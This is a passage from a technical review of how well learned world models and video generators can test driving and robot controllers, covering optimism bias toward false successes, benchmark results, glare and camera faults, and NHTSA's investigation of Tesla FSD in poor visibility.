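The same researchers then checked whether the neutral model's predictions could help choose between actions. In 200 difficult NAVSIM scenes, two driving networks had each proposed a path, and only one of the two was acceptable. The researchers generated a video for each path, scored the videos for safety, progress and comfort, and picked the path with the higher score. The average driving score was 0.637 with Vista's videos and 0.783 with the neutral model's. Always picking the better path would have given 0.959.

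They also drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart, on a controlled route in Wisconsin. In some of the six trials, the dummy emerged from behind a parked vehicle. A safety driver was at the wheel throughout, and the researchers ran the world models afterwards on the recorded frames. For five moments before the dummy started to cross and five after, each model generated one video of the van braking and one of it driving on. The researchers counted a choice as correct if it matched what the safety driver had done.

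Before the crossing, Vista's videos led to the correct choice at all 30 moments and the neutral model's at 27. The three errors were all unnecessary braking at the last moment before the dummy moved. Once the dummy was crossing, the neutral model's videos led to braking at all 30 moments, but Vista's at only 9. In one example with Vista, the dummy stayed at a nearly constant distance although the van was supposed to be driving towards it.

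These figures come from six trials on one route, so they are only a rough guide to performance elsewhere. They do show the bias on footage that neither model saw in training, which the accident clips alone could not. The neutral model takes about 23 seconds to generate 25 frames, so it is still too slow to steer a moving car.

### Failed grasps in robot world models

The same error is easier to study in robots, because a failed grasp is cheap and usually harmless. Researchers can take a successful demonstration, alter the commands so that the robot should fail, and see what a world model generates. Robotics papers usually call the controller a policy.

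Yang and colleagues altered commands in six ways: gripping too weakly, releasing too early, letting the object slip while carrying it, wobbling on contact, tilting the wrist and overshooting the target. They tested 12 versions of world models and video generators this way, using an AI system as the judge. Its judgments matched those of human experts on more than 85% of a separate set of samples.

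Six of the versions take motor commands as input, as a controller test requires. They showed the failure in only 13% to 49% of cases and a success in the rest. Wan 2.1 scored highest, at 87%, but it takes written instructions. Those instructions describe the failure, which probably makes it easier to reproduce than a slightly weaker grip encoded in a list of motor commands.

With further training on successful demonstrations, the smaller version of the DreamDojo model went from completing 14% of ordinary tasks to 92%, but the share of failures it preserved fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. The larger version preserved only 12.8% of failures both before and after. Nearly all of these scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 test cases per model, so the smaller version would have gone from preserving 19 failures to 9.

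Yang and colleagues assumed that the altered commands would fail and did not run them on a robot. Xu and colleagues used the same six alterations at a range of strengths and ran every altered sequence in a simulator. In their main test set, 484 sequences failed and 1,196 still succeeded. On a real robot arm, though, three of the four alterations they tried always caused a failure at the strengths tested. Some predictions counted as false successes in *MiraBench* may therefore have been correct, depending on how strong its alterations were.

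Their own test avoids this problem because it counts only failures that actually happened. They studied Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts future images and scores each planned action, with higher scores for success. The released model scored 79% of the 484 failing sequences above 0.5, which they counted as predicting success. Its average score was 0.601 for failing sequences and 0.603 for the successful sequences used to make them, so it barely distinguished the two.

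To repair the model, Xu and colleagues trained it further on altered sequences and their true outcomes, including sequences that still succeeded. This added several actions from the same scene with different outcomes, which the training data lacked according to the theorem. The share of failures scored as successes fell to between 30% and 43% in four separate training runs. Only 53 of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations entirely absent from the training data, so the result is stronger evidence about new actions in familiar scenes than about new scenes.

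They repeated the experiment with Ctrl-World, a world model that generates video, and a real arm that picks up a cup. This time they checked whether the final generated image was closer to a photograph of the real success or of the real failure. They ran two rounds with 15 failing sequences each. After further training on successful demonstrations alone, 27 of the 30 predictions were closer to the success. Adding the altered sequences to the training reduced this to 10.

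Three human raters, who did not know which model had produced each video, counted fewer successes than the image comparison did. In the first round, they saw a success in 8 of 15 videos from the model before repair, while the image comparison counted 13. After the repair, they saw none, while the image comparison counted 6. The image comparison seems to exaggerate the bias, but both measures show a large improvement.

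Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, trained their world model further without running the altered actions. People can spot many errors without knowing the true ending, such as an object rising with a gripper that has missed it. The researchers asked people to mark such defects in tens of thousands of videos, trained a second network to recognise them, and used its scores to train the world model. On 160 altered actions, the share of videos with an implausible interaction fell from 48.1% to 6.3%, as judged by three people. This method needs no new robot recordings, but it rewards endings that look possible. If a cup could plausibly either slip or hold, the second network's scores can't show which would really happen.

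### How false successes distort a success rate

A tester often wants one number from a world model, the controller's success rate. Let *s* be the true rate, *o* the share of real failures that the world model turns into successes, and *m* the share of real successes that it turns into failures. The success rate in the generated videos is then

$$\hat s = s(1-m) + (1-s)\,o, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat s - s = (1-s)\,o - s\,m.$$

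Only failures can become false successes, so the success rates of the controllers that fail most often are inflated the most. With *o* = 20% and *m* = 0, a controller that succeeds 10% of the time appears to succeed 28% of the time, almost three times its true rate, while one that succeeds 90% of the time appears to succeed 92% of the time.

Li and colleagues measured this effect with four robot controllers on three two-armed tasks in RoboTwin, a conventional physics simulator. The controllers succeeded in 96 of 240 runs, or 40%. Li and colleagues then replayed the recorded actions in two world models, and people judged the outcome of each video without knowing which model had made it.

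| World model | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures | Generated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 26 of 144 | 13 of 96 | 45.4% |
| DreamTrue | 12 of 144 | 11 of 96 | 40.4% |

In a straight-line fit to the Ctrl-World results, with one data point for each combination of task, controller and visual setting, the world model adds 8.7 percentage points to the success rate of a controller that never succeeds and less than one point to that of a controller that always does. If the two error rates were the same for every controller, the formula would predict a steeper drop. They probably vary, because it is easier to show a robot failing when it never gets near the object than when it narrowly misses.

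DreamTrue's average is almost exactly right, but partly because its 12 false successes and 11 false failures nearly cancel out. A tester who compared only the averages would not notice that 23 of the 240 outcomes were wrong.

When a controller rarely fails, hiding a few failures can greatly lower its apparent failure rate while barely changing its success rate. If a world model preserved only 9% of failures, the share of crashes that Vista reproduced, the car that fails on 1 real drive in 500 would appear to fail on 1 in about 5,600. A tester would need nearly 17,000 generated drives for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, compared with about 1,500 real drives.

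False failures also matter more for such a controller. Suppose a world model preserved 86% of the crashes but also added a collision to 1% of safe drives. In 10,000 drives, engineers would have to pick out about 17 genuine crashes from 100 invented ones. This would be tedious but workable for falsification, where somebody checks each failure anyway. But the estimated failure rate would be almost six times the true rate.

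### Lower optimism without better prediction

A world model that shows every action failing has no optimism bias, but it is useless as a test. Xu and colleagues found that the released Cosmos Policy model came close to this on LIBERO-10, a set of longer robot tasks. It scored only 2.5% of failing sequences as successes, but it also scored 99.7% of successful sequences as failures. The repair, which used altered sequences from a different set of tasks, left both figures almost unchanged.

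They therefore also calculated how often a randomly chosen successful sequence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failing one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. On LIBERO-10, the figure for the repaired model was 49%. On the main test set, the repair raised the figure from 50% to 74%, but the share of successful sequences scored as failures also rose, from 31% to 38%.

Another of their experiments shows how the choice of training data can lower optimism in a misleading way. They trained one copy of the model on 140 recent failures from a controller's own runs and another on 140 failures from altered demonstrations. Everything else, including the number of successful examples and the training length, was the same.

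| Failures added to the training data | Failing sequences scored as successes | Average score, failing | Average score, successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 |
| 140 from a controller's own runs | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 |
| 140 from altered demonstrations | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 |

The controller's own failures lowered the model's scores for failing and successful sequences almost equally, so optimism fell only because more scores dropped below 0.5. Altered demonstrations lowered scores mainly for the sequences that fail. Xu and colleagues caution that the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing, and that the test itself used altered demonstrations. The comparison therefore does not show that a controller's own failures are useless.

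The driving study passes the corresponding check, since the neutral model generated collisions in 86% of the crash clips and 8% of ordinary clips from the same collection. The 86% figure alone could also have come from a model that had learned to add a crash to any dashcam footage.

### Where generated and real success rates agree

Several studies have found that world models can rank controllers correctly. The largest is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), which adapted the video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot and checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. Eight versions of a controller attempted five tabletop tasks in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The world model ranked the versions accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated with the real ones.

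Its success rates were also lower than the real ones, so world models do not always overestimate success. But the average does not show how many individual failures became successes, because false failures could have outnumbered false successes.

To test unfamiliar scenes, Choromanski and colleagues used an image editor to change the background, add soft toys as distractions or replace the object to pick up, and then rebuilt the edited scenes on a real table. For the best controller, the world model correctly predicted that new objects would hurt performance most, followed by a new background and then soft toys. Comparing controllers on new objects was harder because all of them did badly.

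The researchers also used edited scenes to look for dangerous behaviour. In one generated video, the robot touched a person's hand as it reached for a block. In another, it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still inside. Both behaviours recurred when they staged the scenes with real props.

Many of these failures depend on where the arm goes. With new objects, for instance, the controller often reached for a familiar object instead of the one named in the instruction. A world model can show this error by moving the arm as commanded, without predicting whether a grip will hold. Choromanski and colleagues report that their model still simulates contact with small objects poorly, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere during a grasp. The episodes lasted eight seconds, and people judged the outcomes.

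Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report even closer agreement in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*. They trained a world model further on altered actions, with rewards for following the commands and for physical plausibility. They then used it to estimate the success rates of six robot controllers, with GPT-5 judging the generated videos. The correlation between these estimates and the success rates in 90 real runs per controller was 0.983, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

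This test was easier than a closed-loop one in an important way, because the world model received actions that each controller had chosen in response to real images. If a robot missed a cup and reached for it again, the commands already included the second reach, which could reveal that the first had failed. In a closed loop, the controller would react to the generated images, so if they falsely showed a successful grasp, it would carry on as if it held the cup.

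Generated success rates can also correlate highly with real ones despite a large optimism bias. If *o* and *m* are the same for every controller and add up to less than 1, the generated success rate rises linearly with the true one. With *o* = 50% and *m* = 0, true success rates of 20%, 50% and 80% become 60%, 75% and 90%. The ranking and the correlation are perfect, although the world model turns half of all failures into successes. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found a mild version of this with three controllers and three real tasks, using only five real runs for each combination. Both of its world models made the tasks look easier than they were, but the one with extra training tracked the differences between controllers better.

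So a world model can be good enough to choose the better of two controllers but not to tell whether that controller is safe.

### Seven world models in a closed loop

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding comparison in *WorldFailBench*. Five controllers each attempted 20 two-armed tasks in the RoboTwin simulator, with 50 runs per task. The controllers then repeated the tasks from the same starting scenes inside seven world models, reacting to the generated images. People or AI judges decided the outcomes, and experts labelled how and where each failed run went wrong.

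For each task, Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the five controllers' success rates in the simulator and in the world model, and averaged these correlations over the tasks. The best world model reached 0.597, the next best 0.260, and two were below zero. Chance variation between runs cannot explain the low correlations, because repeating the simulator runs gave a correlation of 0.942.

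Ctrl-World scored 0.173 here, compared with 0.860 in the test by Li and colleagues, which used the same simulator. The two teams used different tasks and may have adapted the model differently, but the earlier test was probably also easier because it replayed recorded actions and calculated one correlation across all tasks. A model can do well on such a correlation just by showing that some tasks are harder than others.

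Zhang and colleagues also looked at where in the task the failures happened. When one controller sorted blocks by size in the simulator, 66% of all its runs failed while it was grasping the small block and 16% while it was putting a block down. In the world model DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on the generated runs would have tried to improve how the controller puts blocks down instead of how it grasps the small one.

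The last part of the benchmark tests the boundary between success and failure. Zhang and colleagues searched the simulator for pairs of scenes that differed only slightly, in the position, angle or size of an object, but in which a controller's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. They selected 60 pairs, confirmed them with new simulator runs, and ran the same controllers on both scenes in each world model. In 400 of the 420 comparisons, the difference in success rate was smaller in the world model than in the simulator.

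A smaller difference could mean too much success in the bad scene, too little in the good one, or both, so this result does not directly measure optimism. All three have much the same effect on falsification, because the search depends on detecting which changes lower the success rate. In one pair, a controller had to pick up a bottle, and turning the bottle by 20 degrees cut the controller's success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%. After the same turn, the success rate fell by only 20 points in two of the seven world models, stayed the same in one, and rose in the other four. A search that followed the results from those four would have moved away from the failure.

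## Glare, unusual markings and camera faults in experiments and crash investigations

A gap in a generator can hide a failure only if the missing condition makes the controller fail. Researchers can check this without a generator by adding the condition to recorded photographs or a conventional simulator and seeing whether the controller fails. They have tested glare, confusing road markings and camera faults this way, though there is much more evidence on camera faults than on the other two. Crash investigations add evidence from public roads.

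### What a low sun does to an image

When the sun shines into a camera, the pixels it hits saturate, meaning they reach their maximum value. Any difference between two saturated pixels is lost, and later processing cannot recover it. If the top of a truck lies inside the saturated patch, the image contains no edge there for a network to detect.

The lens also scatters some sunlight over the rest of the picture as a haze, called veiling glare. Suppose the road has brightness *a* and a darker truck has brightness *b*. A veil of brightness *v* adds the same amount to both, so the difference between them stays the same but the contrast falls:

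$$\text{contrast} = \frac{(a+v)-(b+v)}{(a+v)+(b+v)} = \frac{a-b}{a+b+2v}.$$

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.6, the contrast is 25% without a veil and 7% with a veil of 2.

How much this matters depends on how the image is processed before it reaches the controller. Giving every image the same average brightness, as Katz and colleagues did, would cancel a uniform veil of glare, provided the exposure stayed the same and no pixel saturated. It would not cancel glare that was much stronger near the sun.

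Some light also bounces between the glass elements of the lens and reaches the sensor as separate bright spots, called ghosts. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, describe them as coloured spots that lie along an imaginary line and can cover details of the scene. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025), which deals with spacecraft cameras, notes that a light source slightly outside the field of view can cause the same artefacts. A tester who searched generated images for a visible sun would therefore miss some relevant cases.

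Glare is hard for a generator to learn partly because it depends on the lens as well as the scene. *PaniCar* (2025), a study of how emergency-vehicle lights affect driver-assistance cameras, lists manufacturing imperfections and tiny scratches from everyday use among the causes of flare, the general term for such artefacts. If a test fleet records with new lenses, a generator that reproduces its images perfectly may still show less flare than a five-year-old car's camera would record on the same road.

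### What a limited brightness range loses

An ordinary digital image has 256 brightness levels for each colour. A white wall in sunlight can reach the top level, and the sun gets the same level even though it is much brighter.

The lost brightness range need not matter if the controller's own camera recorded the glare. Light scatters in the lens before the sensor cuts off the brightness, so the stored image already contains the veil and ghosts. The lost range matters when a tester wants to add glare to a clear image or work out how another lens would have recorded the scene.

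If the sun covers 0.01% of a picture and is 100,000 times as bright as the rest, it supplies ten times as much light as everything else together. A lens that spreads 1% of all the light evenly across the picture then adds a veil equal to 11% of the average brightness of the rest of the scene. If the stored image has capped the sun at four times that average, the same calculation gives a veil of only 1%, so the added glare is one-eleventh as strong as it should be.

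Cameras with a high dynamic range, which record a wider span of brightness, reduce this error but may not remove it. *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that even these cameras often have trouble capturing a scene's full range of brightness. This limits methods that try to remove glare by modelling how the lens spreads light from each point and reversing that spread.

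### Tests with glare

According to *PaniCar*, researchers had established that flare lowers image quality but had paid little attention to its effect on object detectors. Ceccarelli and Secci added artificial flare, at random positions and angles, to street photographs from KITTI, a driving dataset recorded in Karlsruhe. They then scored six car-detection networks out of 100 on average precision, which combines the share of cars found with the share of detections that are correct.

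Flare lowered the scores of the four single-camera detectors by about 27 to 32 points. The least affected fell from 87 to 60 and the most affected from 89 to 57. Two detectors that use a pair of cameras lost at most 13 points, but only one camera in each pair had flare.

None of these networks drives a car. When Ceccarelli and Secci later tested a driving network in a closed loop, they left out flare because it depends on the sun's position and has to change as the car moves. A flare image pasted over every frame would remain even after the car turned away from the sun.

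*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) tested a driving agent in closed loop in CARLA under glare and four other kinds of image damage. The agent had to handle a stop sign, a right turn and a four-lane road. The paper's proposed method, rejection sampling, kept performance higher and steadier than the unprotected agent and two other methods did. But the simulated glare whitens the whole frame, so it represents extreme saturation, not a partial veil or ghosts. Ceccarelli and Secci note that a completely white image is easy to detect automatically. A bright haze over one truck is probably harder to detect, and it leaves enough of the picture for a controller to keep driving.

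*Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (2025) plans the tests for a truck that reverses automatically into a loading bay while a fixed camera checks that nobody is behind it. It concludes that simulation cannot give reliable results for low sun, because glare varies with the lens design, its coatings and the strength of the light. It therefore assigns this case to a physical setup with a scale-model truck. The same objection applies to a generator trained on images from a different lens.

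### Worn, duplicated and hidden markings

Road markings can mislead a controller in two ways. Wear, snow or standing water may hide or erase the line, leaving the network with less information. Roadworks may add a second line beside the old one, giving the network a clear but incorrect line to follow.

The second case can be worse in a closed loop. Take a car with a steering law of the same form as the taxiing aircraft's, which steers against the estimated distance from the centre of the lane. If the true distance is *p* and the network's estimate is off by a constant *b*, the car stops correcting when

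$$p + b = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad p = -b.$$

An old line that shifts the estimate by 1 metre eventually moves the whole car 1 metre sideways, which is more than the 0.8 metres that a car 1.9 metres wide has to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane. Random errors do less harm because they partly cancel out. If a faded line causes independent errors of about 1 metre in each of 20 estimates per second, their average over one second is off by only about 0.2 metres. Real errors from a faded line are likely to persist for several frames, so averaging would help less.

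*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) builds simulated scenes in which light can hide lane markings or imitate them. Driving towards the sun makes markings harder to see, especially white and dashed ones, and reflections from a wet road can hide them completely. At night, a streetlight's reflection may resemble a line that isn't there. The researchers made the streetlights white and yellow because lane markings have the same colours.

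Some of these scenes require a combination of conditions, such as low sun and a wet road, so counting sunny images and wet images separately would not show whether a generator can produce the combination.

Duplicated lines are also difficult for a generator that draws an image from the vehicle's position. Its training images show one centreline, placed to match the recorded position, so it learns a fixed link between the two, which an image with two lines breaks. Geng and colleagues' design produces exactly one image per state, so it could not show both the normal road and the road with a leftover line for a given state. Designs with latent codes could show both only if their training data included roads with leftover lines.

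Fewer studies have directly measured how worn or duplicated lines affect a controller than have tested the effects of image damage. In the clearest closed-loop result so far, a runway intersection led Boeing's TaxiNet off course, but the markings there were interrupted rather than worn.

### Faults in the lens and electronics

The third class of failures starts inside the camera or on its surface. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) catalogues sensor faults and provides software to simulate them. The camera faults include mud and insects on the protective cover, dust on the image sensor that leaves fixed dark spots, and water in the housing that short-circuits the electronics.

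Ceccarelli and Secci compiled a similar list by considering how each part of a camera could fail. The lens can lose focus or get dirty, scratched, wet, fogged or icy. The sensor can have dead pixels. The image processor, which turns raw sensor readings into a finished picture, can fail to remove noise or to correct the coloured fringes that lenses leave around edges.

A generator can easily miss that last group. Recordings normally contain images the processor has already corrected, so uncorrected fringes appear only when the processor fails. Engineers may also discard the few examples, as the *NVIDIA OmniDreams* team did.

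Ceccarelli and Secci applied 130 versions of these faults to the KITTI photographs. The table gives the average precision of three of the six detectors. For dirt, scratches and raindrops, it shows each detector's lowest score among the versions tested.

| Condition | FastBox | ResNet50 | DSGN (two cameras, one faulty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 87 | 88 | 90 |
| Dirt on the lens, worst of 36 | 78 | 78 | 88 |
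| Scratched lens, worst of 16 | 68 | 60 | 87 |
| Raindrops, worst of 5 | 38 | 21 | 81 |
| Coloured fringes, milder | 23 | 56 | 58 |
| Coloured fringes, stronger | 7 | 34 | 24 |

Coloured fringes lowered detection scores more than most of the dirt and scratches did. The effect was even worse for two-camera detectors placing cars in three dimensions. The milder fringes in one camera cut DSGN's score on that task from 71 to 1. By contrast, even 500 dead pixels lowered no detector's score by more than about 4 points.

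The ranking depends on how severe Ceccarelli and Secci made each fault. They simulated dirt and rain by overlaying pictures of dirt or drops on the photograph, and the size and number of the drops affect the score. Real fringes might be fainter than those they added. The results still suggest that a filter meant to improve picture quality can remove something that matters a great deal to a detector.

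### Driving with a damaged camera

Ceccarelli and Secci ran closed-loop tests in CARLA on a driving network that receives one camera image and the car's speed. The network plots a short path, and a simple controller converts it into steering, throttle and braking. They ran 150 drives with clean images and 150 with each of 17 faults, for a total of 2,700. A drive succeeded if the car reached its destination in time without a collision.

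With clean images, the car had four collisions, all on the longest routes. It had five when the images had a single dead pixel and six when they had faint bands across them. The worst results came from completely black images, strong blur, noise, condensation and a scratched lens.

Scratches lowered the detectors' scores by only a few points on average, but the scratch tested in the driving experiment was among the most harmful faults. The two experiments used different networks, and the driving network's images were much smaller, so the same damage may not have been equally severe in both. Still, a tester who chose faults for closed-loop testing by their detector scores might well have left scratches out.

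The driving network's failures under blur and noise are surprising for a different reason. Its training included blurred and noisy images, along with missing pixels and altered colours. This training did not protect the network from blur and noise at the strengths tested, so a generator that produces only mild blur could leave the same weakness undiscovered. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) allows for this in its CARLA tests of cars with a camera and a laser scanner, where some faults are more severe than any in the training data.

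Most collisions happened in turns. On straight roads, the car could usually still avoid a vehicle directly ahead. It completed some straight drives with a black image by going forward until it reached the destination. A controller that receives no usable picture could therefore pass a test made up of easy roads. Some drives also ended without a collision because the car stopped for another vehicle and never set off again.

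### Faults that persist and frames that freeze

A generator does not have to learn every camera fault. A tester can let it draw a clean scene and then add dirt with

$$y = m\,g(s,z) + (1-m)\,d,$$

where *d* is a picture of the dirt and *m* gives the share of light that passes through at each pixel. Blur and dead pixels are just as easy to add. The approach works less well for flare, which has to follow the sun.

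Timing matters as well. A spot of mud covers the same part of the picture in every frame. If a tester draws a new latent code for each frame, and half of all codes show mud in a given place, the chance of mud there for two full seconds at 20 frames per second is

$$0.5^{40} \approx 10^{-12}.$$

The generator can make every muddy frame, but random sampling will practically never produce an unbroken sequence of them. Keeping the same code for a whole drive solves this problem. A formal proof that allows any code at every step already covers such a sequence.

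Dropped frames differ from other camera faults because each image may look perfect. If the camera stalls for half a second and the controller keeps receiving the last image, a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres while the truck ahead stays the same size in the image. A generator that draws each image from the car's current position will never produce this sequence, so the tester has to add it by repeating an old image. Neither Ceccarelli and Secci nor the *Variance-Guided* study tested a brief freeze, because both applied their faults to every frame.

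### Tesla crashes in sun glare, fog and dust

On 17 October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

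FSD relies entirely on cameras to perceive the road. Tesla began removing radar from this task in mid-2021 and introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. Tesla began developing an update to that software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed the first stage and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The number of crashes had risen to nine, with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing document, says the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes with a late or absent warning. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead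 or never detected it.

A warning is of little use unless it leaves the driver time to react and brake. In the braking studies, the simulated car needed about 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would cover another 30 metres before braking. To avoid a stationary truck, that driver would need the warning at least 55 metres away, or 2.75 seconds at that speed.

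Tesla concluded that the updated software might have affected three of the nine incidents. When NHTSA opened the new stage, it extended its concern to both the original and the updated version. It also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related. The number of vehicles rose to about 3.2 million, partly because the 2025 and 2026 models were added.

The accusation concerns the warning software as well as the driving. If such a system is tested with images from a generator that produces only clear views, the right response is always to give no warning, so software that never warns the driver would pass every test.

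### What NHTSA asked Tesla for

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In one of them, NHTSA asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the training, validation and test data for two versions of the warning software. It also asked for the numbers of correct and false alarms and for ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers a warning.

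Knowing the size of Tesla's fleet is not enough to settle that question. The letter quotes a Tesla post saying that its cars together drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, which Tesla gives as a reason why FSD can react safely to rare situations. A fleet that large must encounter glare constantly, but a network learns only from the recordings that engineers select for training.

Other requests concern the trade-off between missed and false warnings. NHTSA asks which changes Tesla made to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility and whether those changes caused the software to miss more real hazards. It also asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed one warning from red to yellow and removed its chime.

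In the letter, NHTSA also asks for a technical description of "direct photon-counting", test results and a list of the cars that have it. Tesla said in April 2025 that this feature eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. If it uses sensor readings before they are converted to ordinary images, as the name suggests, a generator trained on ordinary images could not supply the input needed to test it.

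Tesla had until 12 August to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those for crash details, tests and simulations. The answer to the request about the training data was still due in August. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public reply from Tesla, no recall and no closure of the case.

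Tesla's general position is that drivers must stay attentive and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. In its letter, NHTSA raises the possibility that drivers in the nine crashes did not know the conditions had impaired the system.

### The limits of crash records

None of NHTSA's documents on the case mentions a learned image generator. The crashes therefore show that glare, fog and dust matter to a camera-based system in service, but not that a generator missed those conditions. The totals also don't break down the nine crashes by condition, which matters because a generator that reproduced fog perfectly might still fail on glare.

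The nine crashes alone cannot give a failure rate for glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but the rate would also require the distance driven in glare. The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, Tesla's automatic reporting also receives no data if a crash destroys the car's communication system, so the worst crashes may be the most likely to be missed.

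Records of unusual markings and camera faults are less direct than those of glare. NHTSA is also investigating whether Tesla's system detects and responds to traffic signals, signs and lane markings. FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self driving tech* reports that many drivers involved in accidents said their cars gave no warning before behaving erratically. Those complaints do not establish that any of the markings were worn, duplicated or hidden.

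*Jaguar recalls over 93K Range Rovers due to water pooling* (Miller, 2026) reports a recall over water around the rear-view camera in vehicles from the 2022 to 2026 model years. That camera shows the driver a picture and does not control the car, but the case suggests that camera faults need not occur independently in each car. A design weakness can affect tens of thousands of vehicles of one model, and a test fleet of other models would never record it.

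## Experiments with generators conditioned on rare conditions

If a generator produces glare too rarely, a tester can ask for it. A conditional generator takes a description *c* as input and draws images from *q*(*x* | *c*), the distribution of images that fit the description. Setting *c* to "low sun" puts glare into every drive. In the earlier example, this cuts the number of drives needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure from about 1,500 to six. This calculation assumes that the glare in the requested images varies as real glare does, which it may not.

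### Labels, text, masks and physical values

In a test of traffic-sign recognition, the description given to the generator may be a label such as "stop". Text is more flexible because it can describe a scene such as "a road in a dust storm". A mask marks the part of a picture to change. Song and colleagues describe a method that paints a pedestrian into a chosen rectangle of a street photograph, and a fog generator that takes a clear photograph and a number for the amount of fog. Akinwande and colleagues' braking model also uses a physical value, the sun's height.

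A tester who changes one condition and leaves the road alone doesn't need to know the correct steering angle. The fog test only checks that the controller steers the same way with and without fog, so it cannot catch a controller that makes the same mistake in both pictures.

Industrial systems now accept several kinds of input at once. Waymo (2026) reports that engineers can control its world model with text prompts, driving inputs and scene layouts, and can request rare events such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

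### Turning the results back into a failure rate

A test with glare in every drive says how often the controller fails in glare, but not how often it fails on the road. To get the second figure, the tester divides all driving into conditions that do not overlap and weights each result by the condition's real frequency:

$$p(F) = \sum_c p(c)\,p(F \mid c).$$

Suppose 400 of 1,000 glare drives fail and none of 10,000 ordinary drives do. If glare occurs on 0.5% of real drives, the estimated failure rate is 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.2%. The standard error from the glare drives is about 0.008 percentage points. Failures on ordinary drives could still add up to 0.03 percentage points, even though none were observed, so ordinary drives account for most of the statistical uncertainty.

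When *p*(*c*) is unknown, the failure rate is uncertain too. If glare could occur on anywhere from 0.1% to 2% of drives, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.8%, and generating more drives will not narrow that range. Comparisons between controllers can also depend on *p*(*c*). If controller A fails on 40% of glare drives and 10% of fog drives, while B fails on 20% of each, A is safer only if fog is more than twice as common as glare. A controller that does better in every condition is safer however common each condition is.

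The frequency must also describe the same condition as the prompt. Clocks and maps might show that a fleet's cars face a low sun on 2% of drives, but clouds and buildings might block the sun on three-quarters of those. If the generator produces a dazzling sun every time, a weight of 2% overstates the failure rate from low sun fourfold. And if the tester treats "low sun" and "wet road" as separate conditions and adds their failure rates, drives with both are counted twice.

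Even with perfect frequencies, the formula corrects only how often glare appears. It assumes that *q*(*x* | *c*) matches real driving within each condition, including the large group of drives that fit none of the tester's named conditions.

### Repainting a driving simulator

Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran the most extensive closed-loop experiment with this approach in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*. They used Udacity, a driving simulator with a small set of built-in weather and lighting conditions. At each step, the simulator draws the road, a learned model repaints the frame, the controller steers by the repainted frame, and the simulator moves the car. The simulator's physics therefore determines whether the car leaves its lane.

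They compared three ways to repaint a frame:

- Instruction-editing gives a diffusion model the whole frame and an order such as "change season to autumn".
- Inpainting keeps the road's pixels and draws everything else afresh from a text prompt.
- Inpainting with refinement then partly re-noises the whole picture and cleans it up again, with the edges in the original frame as a guide.

A filter compares the shape of the road in the original and new frames, and rejects the new frame if the similarity is below 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The diffusion models needed 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image, which was too slow for a smooth simulation. Baresi and colleagues therefore trained a CycleGAN, a network that translates pictures from one style to another, to imitate each method in each condition. It takes 12 milliseconds per image and lengthens a test by only 2%.

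The experiments used nine of 52 named conditions, chosen at different distances from the controllers' training images. Sunny, summer and afternoon scenes were the closest, followed by autumn, desert and winter, and then by dust storm, forest and night. Four lane-keeping networks each drove in all nine conditions with all three methods, for a total of 108 simulations of 2,000 steps each.

| Method | Images that passed the filter | Failures, familiar conditions | Failures, intermediate | Failures, unfamiliar | Total |
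|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-editing | 52% | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | over 99% | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 88% | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

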